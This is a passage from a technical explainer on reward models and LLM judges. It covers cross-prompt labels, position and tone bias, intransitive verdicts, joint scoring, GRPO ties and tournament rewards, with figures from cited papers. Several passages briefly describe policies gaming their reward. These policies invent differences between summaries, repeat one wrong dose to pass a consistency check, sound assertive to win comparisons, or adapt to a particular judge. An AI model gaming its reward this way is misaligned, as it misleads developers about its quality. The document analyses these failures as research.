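The theory makes the same assumption, because it uses one value of β for both kinds of pair. In the example above, cross-prompt labels are more accurate because the variance of the difference doubles. If comparing different prompts also lowered the sensitivity β by 29%, from 1 to 0.71, accuracy would fall back to 67.5%, cancelling the benefit.

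We don't know how much sensitivity people lose in practice. But if cross-prompt labels were more accurate, annotators should agree with each other more often, and in Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues' data they agreed less. This suggests that the extra difficulty outweighed the larger gaps, at least for summaries. Cross-prompt labels could still help training, because the reward model can learn more from a less accurate label if it covers a pair that ordinary comparisons leave out.

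When two outputs answer different prompts, it is unclear what standard annotators should use to compare them. One output might be a partly correct proof of a difficult theorem, and the other a perfect answer to a question about the capital of France. The answer about France is better if annotators judge how completely each output answers its prompt, but the proof may be better if they judge how well each output does compared with other attempts at the same prompt. Two careful annotators could disagree only because they apply different standards.

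Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues give a harder case, in which one prompt asks how to cook fried rice and the other asks how to steal a neighbour's wifi. A helpful recipe and a polite refusal may each be the right output for its prompt. If annotators nearly always prefer the recipe, a reward model can fit their labels by scoring all cooking prompts high and all requests for help with theft low, without learning anything about which outputs are good.

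A developer who used those scores to filter training data would keep mediocre recipes and discard good refusals. Cross-prompt labels can determine the offset between prompts, which comparisons within a single prompt leave undetermined, but the offset will be set wrong if annotators mistake an easy or pleasant prompt for a good output.

To avoid this, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues suggest comparing outputs only when their prompts are similar. Answers to two cooking questions are much easier to compare than a recipe and a refusal. However, if annotators compare cooking answers only with each other and tax answers only with each other, the labels don't determine whether a score of 3 means the same on both topics. Some comparisons have to link the two groups, directly or through a chain of related topics. Long chains are less reliable than direct links because errors build up along them, as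 Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed for comparisons in general.

### Finding a useful group

A developer also has to decide which inputs to compare. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues' summarisation data contained 11,800 prompts, which form about 70 million pairs. Annotators can label only a tiny fraction of them, and a random sample will consist mostly of pairs with little in common.

For RLCF, the documents have to be similar but not too similar. If a report about shares is grouped with a football report and a recipe, almost any summary will be closest to its own document. Nearly every output then earns the maximum reward, and the policy has almost nothing to learn from. Dong and colleagues focused on two large collections of short news texts because they considered the documents in other common summarisation datasets too easy to tell apart.

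Near-duplicates cause the opposite problem. Suppose two newspapers print the same agency report with different datelines. No honest summary of the story can distinguish them, so at least one summary will earn less than the full reward, however good it is. The policy can increase its reward only by mentioning the dateline or inventing a difference. Removing near-duplicates before training would help, but the right similarity cut-off depends on the collection and on what readers need to tell apart.

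Distinctiveness may be the wrong goal even when the group is well chosen, because RLCF's reward favours details that differ between the reports over the main point they share. Someone who reads only one of the summaries about Philippine shares mainly needs to know that shares fell, so a pointwise reward for accuracy and coverage would serve that reader better.

### Changing the prompt on purpose

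Developers can also write related inputs instead of searching for them. In *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues judge two responses by their probabilities under contrasting prompts. For example, one version of a prompt might ask for a harmless answer and the other for a harmful one. If a response has a log-probability of −40 under the harmless version and −46 under the harmful one, the difference of 6 suggests that it is harmless. A second response with log-probabilities of −38 and −39 is more probable under both versions, but its difference is only 1, so the first response is preferable.

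Like RLCF, this method uses several inputs but scores one output at a time. It needs no document collection or annotators, and Liu, Bai and colleagues report better results than RLAIF on two Llama 2 models, which are now old. But the reward depends on the model already interpreting "harmless" well. If the model associates harmlessness with a polite tone, polite but dangerous answers will score well.

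RLCD also uses contrasting prompts, but only to generate outputs. Its reward model then scores outputs to one prompt at a time. A developer can therefore get more varied pairs by changing the prompts during data collection, without asking anyone to compare answers to different questions.

*Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) applies the idea to models that take both images and text. If the training pairs differ only in their text, a model can learn to prefer the better-sounding description while making little use of the image. The method therefore contrasts different images as well as different texts. Kim and Yoon report fewer invented details and a closer match between image and text after training on only 5,000 contrastive pairs.

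The same approach could expose text errors that a judge would miss in a single answer. Suppose a user asks for the dose of a drug for an adult, and a second prompt changes "adult" to "small child". If the model gives the same dose both times, at least one answer is probably wrong, and the judge can suspect this without knowing the correct dose for either patient. If the second prompt only paraphrases the first, the dose should stay the same. But a policy can pass the paraphrase test by giving the same wrong dose every time, so the developer would still need a reward for accuracy.

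## Should a judge see one output, two or a whole group?

Suppose a policy has written eight answers to the question about the blue sky. A judge can score each answer separately, compare two at a time, or read all eight together and score or rank them.

In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues consider separate scores more suitable when each output needs a specific value, and comparisons more suitable when relative quality matters more. A judge that reads one output at a time can miss small differences between outputs, while one that reads several together can be swayed by their order or by irrelevant differences.

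### Swapping the order of two outputs

A judge that compares two outputs can change its verdict when their order is swapped, which researchers call position bias. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs. The model picked the better output 67.4% of the time with the pairs in one order and 42.3% with the order reversed.

Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on image judges in *Think Before You Score*, giving three Qwen models the same pairs in both orders. The pairs seem to be edited images, because the average accuracies match the paper's results for image editing. The last column below follows from the other two, because when swapping the order changes the winner, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so those pairs contribute an accuracy of 50%.

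| Judge | Average accuracy | Winner changed after the swap | Accuracy when the winner stayed the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 44.1% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 54.7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 25.5% | 71% |

The 9-billion-parameter model changed its winner on more than half the pairs, so it was less consistent than a judge choosing at random. The largest model was the most consistent, but the test is only weak evidence about the effect of size alone, because the three models come from different generations and the 9-billion model did worse than the 8-billion one.

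When swapping the order of the two outputs didn't change its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter model was as accurate as the 72-billion one. A developer could therefore run a small judge on each pair in both orders and keep only the pairs where the verdicts agree. This would discard 44% of the pairs, probably including many whose outputs are closest in quality.

Training can reduce position bias. Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter judge only when it was right in both orders. They tested it on PPE Correctness, which has about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. The share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. A judge that scores one output at a time avoids position bias because there is no order to swap.

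### Does seeing both outputs improve accuracy?

A judge that scores outputs separately can give two of them the same score, which doesn't help a developer who needs to know which is better. To compare pairwise and pointwise judges fairly, Whitehouse and colleagues trained both on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs, starting from Llama models that are now old. Both kinds of judge wrote out their reasoning first. The pairwise judges then picked the better of two outputs, and the pointwise judges scored a single output from 0 to 10.

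The table shows how often each judge was right, which for a pairwise judge means right in both orders. "Undecided" means a pairwise judge changed its winner after the swap or a pointwise judge gave both outputs the same score. The half-credit columns, calculated from the paper's results, average a pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders and count each pointwise tie as half right.

| Judge | PPE: right | PPE: undecided | PPE: half credit | JudgeBench: right | JudgeBench: undecided | JudgeBench: half credit |
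| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B pairwise | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% | 45.4% | 26.0% | 58.5% |
| 8B pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% | 57.7% | 8.0% | 61.7% |
| 70B pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.6% | 60.0% | 20.6% | 70.8% |
| 70B pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% | 60.0% | 16.6% | 68.3% |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise judges did better. On the strict measure, the pointwise judge was clearly better at 8 billion parameters. At 70 billion, it led by 3.8 points on PPE Correctness and had no lead on JudgeBench.

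However, the strict measure requires a pairwise judge to be right twice, while a pointwise judge only has to put two scores in the right order once. With half credit, the two formats score almost the same on PPE Correctness. On JudgeBench, each format leads once by about three points, which is within the margin of error for 350 pairs. So the pointwise judges were undecided less often, but they weren't noticeably better at telling good outputs from bad ones. When the 70-billion-parameter judges picked a winner on PPE Correctness, the pairwise judge was right 78% of the time and the pointwise judge 75%.

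Pairwise judging has a clearer advantage in the work of Bai and colleagues. When Qwen3.5-9B compared two generated images directly, it judged 66.1% of pairs correctly on one benchmark and 64.5% on another. When it scored each image separately, it gave both images the same score in 40.9% and 56.6% of pairs. Its accuracy fell to 54.6% and 53.5% counting these ties as half correct, and to 58.9% and 59.4% excluding them.

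One plausible reason for the difference is the kind of output. In PPE Correctness, one answer is usually correct and the other isn't, and a judge can check each answer without seeing the other. Two images may both contain everything the prompt asked for and differ only in how realistic they look. Training also matters, since the model's ties fell to 12.2% and 20.7% after Bai and colleagues trained it to score images.

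Developers can reduce ties further by running a pointwise judge several times and averaging the scores. If one output gets 7, 8, 7 and 7 and another gets 7 every time, the averages are 7.25 and 7. Whitehouse and colleagues found that averaging reduced ties and improved accuracy at both model sizes, although each extra run takes more compute.

They also trained a pairwise judge that scored each output. Its scores for right and wrong outputs were further apart than the pointwise judge's, which they attribute to the judge seeing both outputs at once. But a larger gap isn't necessarily more accurate. A judge that sees two outputs may also exaggerate a difference that doesn't matter.

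### Tone and other distractions

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features affect one format more than the other. Four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, first judged pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of general questions. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. The researchers told it to change only the tone and preserve the facts, and even any errors.

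The rewritten answer then beat the original winner in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two directly, but in only 9% when they scored them separately. Position bias doesn't explain this, because each comparison combined the results from both orders. Model size made no consistent difference. The rate for direct comparisons rose from 32.8% with the smaller Llama model to 37.8% with the larger one, but fell from 38.0% to 32.3% in the Qwen family.

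Some of these changes of mind may have been reasonable, since a confident answer can also be clearer. A second experiment therefore used answers whose quality a program could check. Each prompt contained three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and the judges were asked only whether an answer followed them. When both answers followed every rule but differed in tone, judges who scored them separately gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases. In direct comparisons, the judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the prompt allowed ties.

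A judge that gave every answer a 6 would produce just as many ties. The paper also describes each score as an average of the numbers 1 to 7, weighted by the judge's probabilities for them. Two such averages would almost never be identical, so the researchers presumably rounded them before counting ties. Rounding would hide small effects of tone.

Another test suggests that the pointwise judges weren't simply insensitive. Tripathi and colleagues gave judges one answer that followed all the rules and another that broke one, two or three of them. Judges usually identified the better answer in both formats. When the worse answer was rewritten to sound assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, while pointwise accuracy stayed about the same.

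This weakness would matter in training, because a policy could win more comparisons by sounding confident without improving its answers. But the judge models in these experiments are now old, and the researchers took each verdict from the probabilities the judge assigned to the possible verdicts, without having it write an explanation first. A current model that reasons before it judges might be less susceptible.

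### When the verdicts go round in a circle

Pairwise verdicts can also contradict each other. Suppose a judge ranks three outputs differently on three criteria:

| Place | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

If a judge compares outputs A, B and C on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers whichever is better on more criteria, its verdicts can be *intransitive*, meaning that they form a cycle. A might beat B on accuracy and brevity, B might beat C on accuracy and clarity, and C might beat A on clarity and brevity. Each verdict is reasonable, but no set of scores can reproduce all three, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's.

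A pointwise judge that gives each output one fixed score can't produce a cycle of preferences, because the scores always rank the outputs, possibly with ties. To produce a single score, the judge has to weigh accuracy, clarity and brevity against each other.

Cycles can occur even without conflicting criteria. If three outputs are equally good and the judge picks the winner of each pair at random, two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles, so on average a quarter of such triples will be circular.

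Reported rates for language models are lower than that. Tripathi and colleagues found intransitive preferences in 10.8% of samples from the UltraFeedback dataset with Llama 3 8B as the judge, and in 7.6% with Llama 3 70B. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a 2% rate for GPT-4o's comparisons on a five-point scale. The datasets and methods differ, so the choice of judge doesn't fully explain the gap between 2% and 10.8%.

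Better judges seem to produce fewer cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found less intransitivity with GPT-4o than with Llama 3.1 8B. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found less with GPT-4-Turbo than with GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were generally less transitive when the models it compared were closer in quality, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's were about equally intransitive however close the models were. One hypothesis is that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't tell the outputs apart and relied on its biases instead.

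Prompting doesn't easily fix intransitivity. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that earlier researchers tried six prompt templates with limited success. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asking the judge to reason first made its pairwise verdicts more accurate but also more intransitive.

Even a low rate of cycles adds up when a judge compares every pair. Eight outputs contain 56 triples, so a rate of 2% per triple produces about one cycle per prompt on average, and a rate of 7.6% produces about four.

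### Scoring a whole group in one pass

A judge that ranks all the outputs at once can't produce a cycle, but how it ranks two outputs may depend on the others in the group. Tripathi and colleagues tested this by having Llama 3 models rank A and B together with a third output, C, and then replacing C with D. The order of A and B reversed in 10.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1% for the 70-billion one. When C or D came first in the prompt instead of last, the rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. Some of these reversals probably involve outputs so close in quality that any change to the prompt could reverse their order.

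Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built a reward model that scores a group in a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network over its input. It is a multimodal model, which judges written answers to questions about images and videos. The method has four steps:

1. Join the prompt, the image or video and all N outputs into one sequence, with a marker between outputs.
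2. Run the model over the sequence once.
3. Take the vector at the last position of each output.
4. Turn each vector into a score with a small additional network.

Training uses a label for the best output and this loss:

L = −log(e^(r_best) / (e^(r₁) + … + e^(r_N)))

This is the multinomial logit loss used earlier for learning from a single best choice.

The model processes the outputs from left to right, so each output's vector depends on the outputs before it but not on those after it. The first output is in effect scored alone. Replacing it can change all four scores, while replacing the fourth can change only the fourth score. Yang and colleagues shuffled the outputs during training to discourage a preference for any position, but that doesn't guarantee that an output gets the same score in every order.

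Their full model has 4 billion parameters and averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks, higher than GPT-5 (69.5%) and every other open model they tested. On the two benchmarks where the task is to pick the best of four outputs, and guessing would score 25%, it scored 62.5% for images and 50.7% for videos. GPT-5 scored 87.1% on the images.

The researchers compared joint and separate scoring by training both kinds of reward model on a smaller dataset, using two base models. The table also includes the base models without this training, prompted to act as judges.

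| Base model | Method | Average of six benchmarks | Best of four, images | Best of four, videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molmo2-4B | Joint scoring | 64.8% | 52.5% | 47.1% |
| Molmo2-4B | Separate scoring | 54.0% | 41.2% | 37.6% |
| Molmo2-4B | Prompted judge | 59.7% | 61.7% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Joint scoring | 65.1% | 58.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Separate scoring | 63.0% | 49.6% | 40.6% |
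| Qwen3-VL-4B | Prompted judge | 63.5% | 60.8% | 47.9% |

Joint scoring beat separate scoring by 10.8 points with Molmo2-4B, but this overstates the likely benefit. The separate-scoring model was a weak baseline because it did worse than the same base model without reward training. With Qwen3-VL-4B the lead was only 2.1 points, and separate scoring did better on three of the four pairwise benchmarks. Joint scoring was better at picking the best of four, but the untrained Qwen judge was slightly better than both.

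The two models also used different losses, the one above for the joint model and the Bradley–Terry loss for the separate model. These losses are identical for pairs, but 35% of the samples in the full training data had more than two outputs. The results therefore compare two complete methods without isolating how much of the gain came from letting the model see the other outputs.

A cleaner experiment would score each output separately and then put the scores into the same groupwise loss. Yang and colleagues tried a Plackett–Luce loss with joint scoring, and the average fell by one point, to 63.8%. That suggests the choice of loss may not explain the whole gap with Molmo2-4B, but it doesn't show how separate scoring would perform with the same loss.

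They also used both reward models to train Molmo2-4B with GRPO, sampling four outputs per prompt. On WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images, the policy's win rate rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with joint scoring and to 55.8% with separate scoring. The researchers credit the larger gain to the direct contrast between outputs. But a less accurate reward model would probably train a weaker policy anyway, so this result has the same problem as the accuracy comparison.

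Joint scoring is faster because the judge processes the prompt once instead of once per output. If a prompt has P tokens (the units a model reads, such as word fragments) and each of N outputs has R tokens, separate scoring processes N(P + R) tokens and joint scoring processes P + NR. The saving is larger when the prompt is long relative to the outputs. For a video of 10,000 tokens and four answers of 200 tokens each, joint scoring reduces the total from 40,800 tokens to 10,800. For a written question of 200 tokens and four answers of 400 tokens each, it reduces the total from 2,400 to 1,800.

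The measured speed-ups with four outputs fit this pattern, at up to 3.9 times for videos and about 2 times for images. A developer could get much of the same saving with separate scoring by storing the model's calculations for the prompt and reusing them for each output. Yang and colleagues measured speed with up to 16 outputs but accuracy with no more than four, so it is unclear how well the method judges larger groups.

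### A written ranking of the whole group

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also judges a whole group in one call, but its model writes out its assessment. Given a prompt, several outputs and a principle such as "prefer clear, concise language without jargon", the model writes its reasoning, a score for each output and a ranking from best to worst. Changing the principle can change the ranking without retraining.

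The training reward gives 85% of its weight to accuracy and 15% to format, which includes whether the scores agree with the ranking. The accuracy part penalises some mistakes more than others. If the correct scores for A, B and C are 5, 2 and 1, the penalty is larger for swapping A and B than for swapping B and C. The model also gets partial credit for scores close to the correct ones.

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,002 rankings, each covering roughly eight or nine outputs, which is equivalent to 31,806 pairs. To produce the correct answers, four language models scored and ranked each group, and an algorithm kept the parts on which they largely agreed. Two people then checked each result, and the researchers kept only rankings that both accepted. The two checkers agreed on whether a ranking was valid 89% of the time.

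Using four models makes the benchmark more reliable than using one, but it may favour groupwise judges. The four models read the outputs side by side, so a groupwise judge could match their rankings partly because seeing the outputs as a group affects it in the same way. A pointwise judge that disagrees with those rankings might still be right.

### Can the judge reject every output?

A pairwise judge that has to name a winner can't reject both outputs, but the prompt can offer "neither is acceptable" as an answer, much as Rho and Lee let annotators reject every output. A pointwise judge can reject both by giving each a low score.

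However, a low score only means "bad" if training or the prompt ties particular scores to levels of quality. Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded their pointwise judge for scoring the better of two outputs higher. Scores of 9 and 8 earned the same reward as scores of 2 and 1, so the training didn't define what a 2 means. Yang and colleagues' loss has the same limitation because it also depends only on the differences between scores.

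Bai and colleagues instead first trained their judge on scores from a written scale. A 0 means completely unusable, a 5 partly usable and an 8 generally usable with minor defects. An image that lacks the main thing the prompt asked for gets a 0, however attractive it is. Their judge reads one output at a time, but a judge that reads several together can also learn a fixed scale. Yu and colleagues train theirs by comparing each score with a target from 1 to 5, so it loses reward if it gives a 4 to the best of several terrible answers.

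The other outputs in a group could still raise or lower the score a joint judge gives each one. A mediocre answer may look good next to seven nonsensical ones. Before relying on the scores, a developer could give the judge groups in which every output should fail and check that it passes none of them. The developer could also have the judge score the same output in a strong group and in a weak one to see how much the other outputs affect its score.

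### The number of calls for eight outputs

The three formats require very different amounts of compute. The table shows the number of calls needed to judge eight outputs, assuming that the prompt and each output are 500 tokens long.

| Method | Judge calls | Outputs read, including repeats | Tokens read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each output separately | 8 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Every pair, in one order | 28 | 56 | 42,000 |
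| Every pair, in both orders | 56 | 112 | 84,000 |
| All outputs together | 1 | 8 | 4,500 |

Comparing every pair of G outputs takes G(G − 1)/2 calls, or twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders. For 16 outputs, that means 120 or 240 calls, compared with 16 to score each output separately and one to judge them all together. Bai and colleagues chose pointwise rewards partly to avoid these extra calls, because reinforcement learning may need scores for large groups at every step.

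Judges that reason before answering also have to write out their reasoning. Whitehouse and colleagues' pairwise judges wrote about 500 tokens per comparison, and their pointwise judge wrote 300 to 400 per output. Scoring eight outputs separately would therefore take about 2,400 to 3,200 tokens, while 56 comparisons would take about 28,000. A joint judge has to discuss all eight outputs in one answer, so that answer will be longer than the text for a single score or comparison. Yang and colleagues' model writes no text, which saves these tokens but means it can't explain its scores.

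A joint call needs a longer context because the judge reads all the outputs at once. Eight outputs of 10,000 tokens each would take up at least 80,000 tokens. The judge also can't start until the last output is ready, whereas a pointwise judge can score each output as soon as the policy finishes it.

Order effects are harder to check in a large group because eight outputs have 40,320 possible orders, while two have only two. A developer can shuffle the outputs a few times and average the scores. Judging all eight outputs together in eight shuffled orders takes as many calls as scoring each output separately, but uses 36,000 tokens instead of 8,000.

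Pairwise judging takes less compute if the judge compares only some of the pairs, or compares each output with one reference. An output's reward then depends partly on what the judge compared it with.

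## What happens when an output's reward depends on the other outputs?

GRPO compares each output's reward with the group's mean, so an output's advantage always depends on the other outputs to the same prompt, even if its reward does not.

When each output is scored independently, a better output in the group lowers the others' advantages but not their rewards, as in the earlier example with four outputs. If the reward is instead 1 for winning a direct comparison and 0 for losing, a better output can also lower the others' rewards. The outputs are then compared twice, first to set their rewards and again when GRPO computes their advantages.

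### What GRPO does with independent scores

Even when each output is scored independently, GRPO doesn't simply maximise the average reward. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO's objective depends on the size of the group. In a group of two outputs with different rewards, each reward is one standard deviation from the mean, so the advantages are always 1 and −1. GRPO then uses only which output scored higher, and rewards of 2.0 and 1.9 have the same effect as rewards of 10 and 0. In a very large group, the size of the gap matters too, because the advantage approaches the output's reward minus the policy's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the policy's rewards.

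When rewards are noisy, groups of two and very large groups can favour different outputs. Suppose output A always gets a reward of 1, while output B gets 10 in four cases out of ten and 0 in the rest. A wins 60% of direct comparisons, so groups of two make A more likely. B has the higher average reward, 4, so very large groups make B more likely.

Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by β, for moving far from the original model. With ordinary RLHF, the best policy under this penalty multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Multiplying every reward by ten would make that policy favour the best outputs much more strongly. The same change would have no effect in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and so cancels the factor.

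The penalty may also restrain GRPO very little. In early 2025, Hugging Face's training library set β to 0.04 by default. Vojnovic and Yun analyzed questions with two possible answers and groups of two. Their analysis implies that, at this β, an answer that always scores higher than the other ends up with at least 96% of the probability, however rare it was before training.

### When all the rewards tie

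If every output in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the policy update for that prompt, whether the outputs are all perfect or all useless.

Ties are common with pass/fail rewards. If each of K outputs passes independently with probability p, they all tie with probability pᴷ + (1 − p)ᴷ. For eight outputs, this probability is 0.8% when p is 50%, 66% when p is 5% or 95%, and 92% when p is 1% or 99%. The policy therefore learns mostly from prompts of medium difficulty.

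A more detailed pointwise score can break a tie, just as a comparison can. In *R2QRec*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recommend products by writing search queries. The model reads a user's history and writes five queries, and a fixed search system merges the results into one ranked list. The reward depends on the rank of the item the user chose next.

A binary reward would be 1 if that item appeared in, say, the top ten and 0 otherwise. R2QRec uses −log(1 + rank) instead. Suppose the model writes four sets of queries for one user:

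| Rank of the chosen item | Binary reward | Log-rank reward | GRPO advantage with log-rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 0 | −2.77 | 1.22 |
| 40 | 0 | −3.71 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0 | −5.30 | −0.43 |
| 900 | 0 | −6.80 | −1.40 |

With the binary reward, all four advantages would be zero. In an earlier study on book recommendations, about 88% of training steps had a zero reward gradient with binary feedback, compared with 6.4% with log-rank feedback. Chen and colleagues give no further details of that study, and their main experiments don't compare the final recommendations under the two rewards. The figures therefore show how often the policy received a signal from the rewards, but not how much it improved.

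Chen and colleagues also prove that rank feedback never leaves more tied groups than binary feedback does. If two outputs have different binary rewards, one item is inside the top ten and the other is outside it, so their ranks must differ too. But outputs with different ranks can have the same binary reward, as the table shows.

Another experiment, on film recommendations, removed the comparison by generating only one set of queries per user. The mean reward is then the reward of that one set, so the advantage is always zero. NDCG for the top ten results was 4.37%, almost the same as the 4.33% before reinforcement learning. With four sets per user, it reached 5.07%.

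A more detailed score helps only if the extra detail reflects a real difference in quality. A query that moves the right book from position 900 to 200 has probably come closer to the user's interests, even though no user looks that far down the list. The logarithm also keeps changes at distant positions from dominating the reward, since moving from second place to first adds 0.41 and moving from 200th to 199th adds only 0.005. An essay has no such natural scale, so asking a judge for more decimal places may only add noise.

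### Pairwise advantages don't break ties

Some methods keep independent scores but calculate the advantage from pairs. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LamPO*, argue that a group's mean hides which outputs beat which others. For K outputs, their advantage is:

Aᵢ = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (rᵢ − rⱼ) σ((sᵢ − sⱼ)/τ)

The sum covers every other output j. Here, s is the log-probability that the policy gave an output, σ is the sigmoid function, and τ controls how strongly the log-probabilities matter. If all the rewards are equal, every term is zero, so LamPO has the same problem with ties as GRPO.

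The pairs alone don't add anything either. If every weight σ were ½, the sum would reduce to the reward minus the group's mean, multiplied by a constant. Only the weights make LamPO different from GRPO without the standard deviation. Suppose a correct output gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and the wrong one's log-probability under the policy is 3 higher. At the default τ of 1.5, the correct output's advantage is 0.12 and the wrong one's is −0.88, so the update mainly suppresses a mistake the policy was likely to make.

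With three small models, LamPO's average score on four reasoning benchmarks was 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than GRPO's. But Yuan and colleagues also rewarded LamPO's outputs for word overlap with a reference solution, which can break ties among wrong answers, and they don't state whether GRPO received the same reward. Without the overlap reward, LamPO with Qwen3-1.7B scored 89.2% on the MATH-500 problem set, compared with 89.3% for GRPO. LamPO still led on a 2024 mathematics competition, by 45.3% to 42.1%.

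### Turning a tournament into a reward

For long, open-ended answers, there may be no correct solution to check and no natural ranking to use. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, reward research reports by making them compete. The policy writes eight reports for a prompt, using web search, and a judge receives the prompt, a list of five to seven criteria and some of the reports. In the version with pairs, a tournament works like a knockout competition:

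1. Shuffle the eight reports and split them into four pairs.
2. Ask the judge to pick a winner from each pair, and give each winner one point.
3. Pair the four winners, and then the two that remain, in the same way.

The champion gets 3 points, the runner-up 2, the losing semi-finalists 1 each and the other four 0. This tournament takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 judge calls. The other version splits the eight reports into two groups of four, and the judge picks two winners from each. The judge then picks two of those four winners, so this version takes only 3 calls.

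The results of a single tournament depend heavily on the draw. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, the second-best report has a 1 in 7 chance of meeting the best one in the first round and scoring no points. Yang and colleagues therefore run up to eight tournaments and add up the points. With three tournaments, the chance that the two reports meet in the first round every time is 1 in 343.

They then rescale the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and add 1 for any report in the required format. GRPO turns the results into advantages as usual. Rescaling affects only how much winning counts relative to following the format. If all eight reports have the right format, it makes no difference, because GRPO's own normalisation would cancel it.

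A single tournament can't leave all eight reports tied, because the judge has to pick winners. This ensures there is a training signal, but the signal can be false. If the eight reports are equally good, one still wins the tournament, and its advantage is about 2.0, the same as if it were far better than the rest. With shuffling, random verdicts average out over many prompts, but a consistent bias does not. A judge that slightly prefers longer reports could turn tiny differences in length into large advantages.

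### Does the tournament work better?

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, and evaluated it on Deep Research Bench. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B. The first table gives the baselines' overall scores after one and two epochs (passes over the training data). Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and GDPO normalises the scores for each criterion separately before combining them.

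| Baseline | Judge calls per prompt | First epoch | Second epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 32.13 | – |
| Dr. GRPO, one overall score | 8 | 35.95 | 37.38 |
| Dr. GRPO, a score for each criterion | 40–56 | 36.97 | 37.51 |
| GRPO, one overall score | 8 | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| GRPO, a score for each criterion | 40–56 | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| GDPO | 40–56 | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |

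In the last baseline, each report's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Yang and colleagues based this baseline on ArenaRL, another 2026 method that trains language model agents with tournament rankings. The second table gives the results for their own method.

| Tournaments per prompt | Pairs: calls | Pairs: first epoch | Pairs: second epoch | Fours: calls | Fours: first epoch | Fours: second epoch |
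| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 3 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 6 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 9 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 12 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 24 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The best tournament scored 6.03 points more than the best baseline after the first epoch and 4.38 points more after the second. Yang and colleagues give the second lead as 4.52 points, but that is the lead over the win-rate baseline (50.57), and GDPO scored slightly higher (50.71).

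Even that overstates the typical benefit, because it compares the best of ten tournament settings with baselines that had one setting each. The ten settings averaged 51.8 after the second epoch, 1.1 points above GDPO, and four scored below GDPO. GDPO also shows that separate scores can do as well as comparing every pair, if the developer combines them carefully.

The number of tournaments had no consistent effect. Three tournaments with pairs gave the best result after the first epoch, but the worst of the pairs settings after the second. Eight tournaments with groups of four went from the worst result to the best between the same two epochs. Yang and colleagues suggest that knockout pairs help early in training, when some reports are clearly bad, and that larger groups suit later training, when the reports are closer in quality.

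Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. Repeating a tournament should only make the same reward less noisy, so it is hard to see why, with groups of four, three tournaments would do so much worse than two or four tournaments. Each score comes from a single training run, and scores may vary by several points between runs.

Another concern is that the same model rewarded the reports in training and scored them in the tables, so Yang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-30B, rescore the first-epoch policies. Tournaments kept their lead under the new judge, scoring 38.6 to 43.1, compared with 35.5 for the win rate and 33.5 for GDPO. GRPO with a score for each criterion fell from the second-best baseline to the worst trained one, at 24.2, which suggests that its policy had adapted to the first judge. Yang and colleagues didn't repeat this check for the second epoch, and both judges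 are Qwen models.

On HealthBench-Professional, a set of medical tasks, the differences were much smaller. Two tournaments with pairs scored 52.5 and the win rate scored 51.7, while one, three and four tournaments scored 51.1 to 51.6. Tournaments beat every method that scored reports separately, though the best of those scored 50.6.

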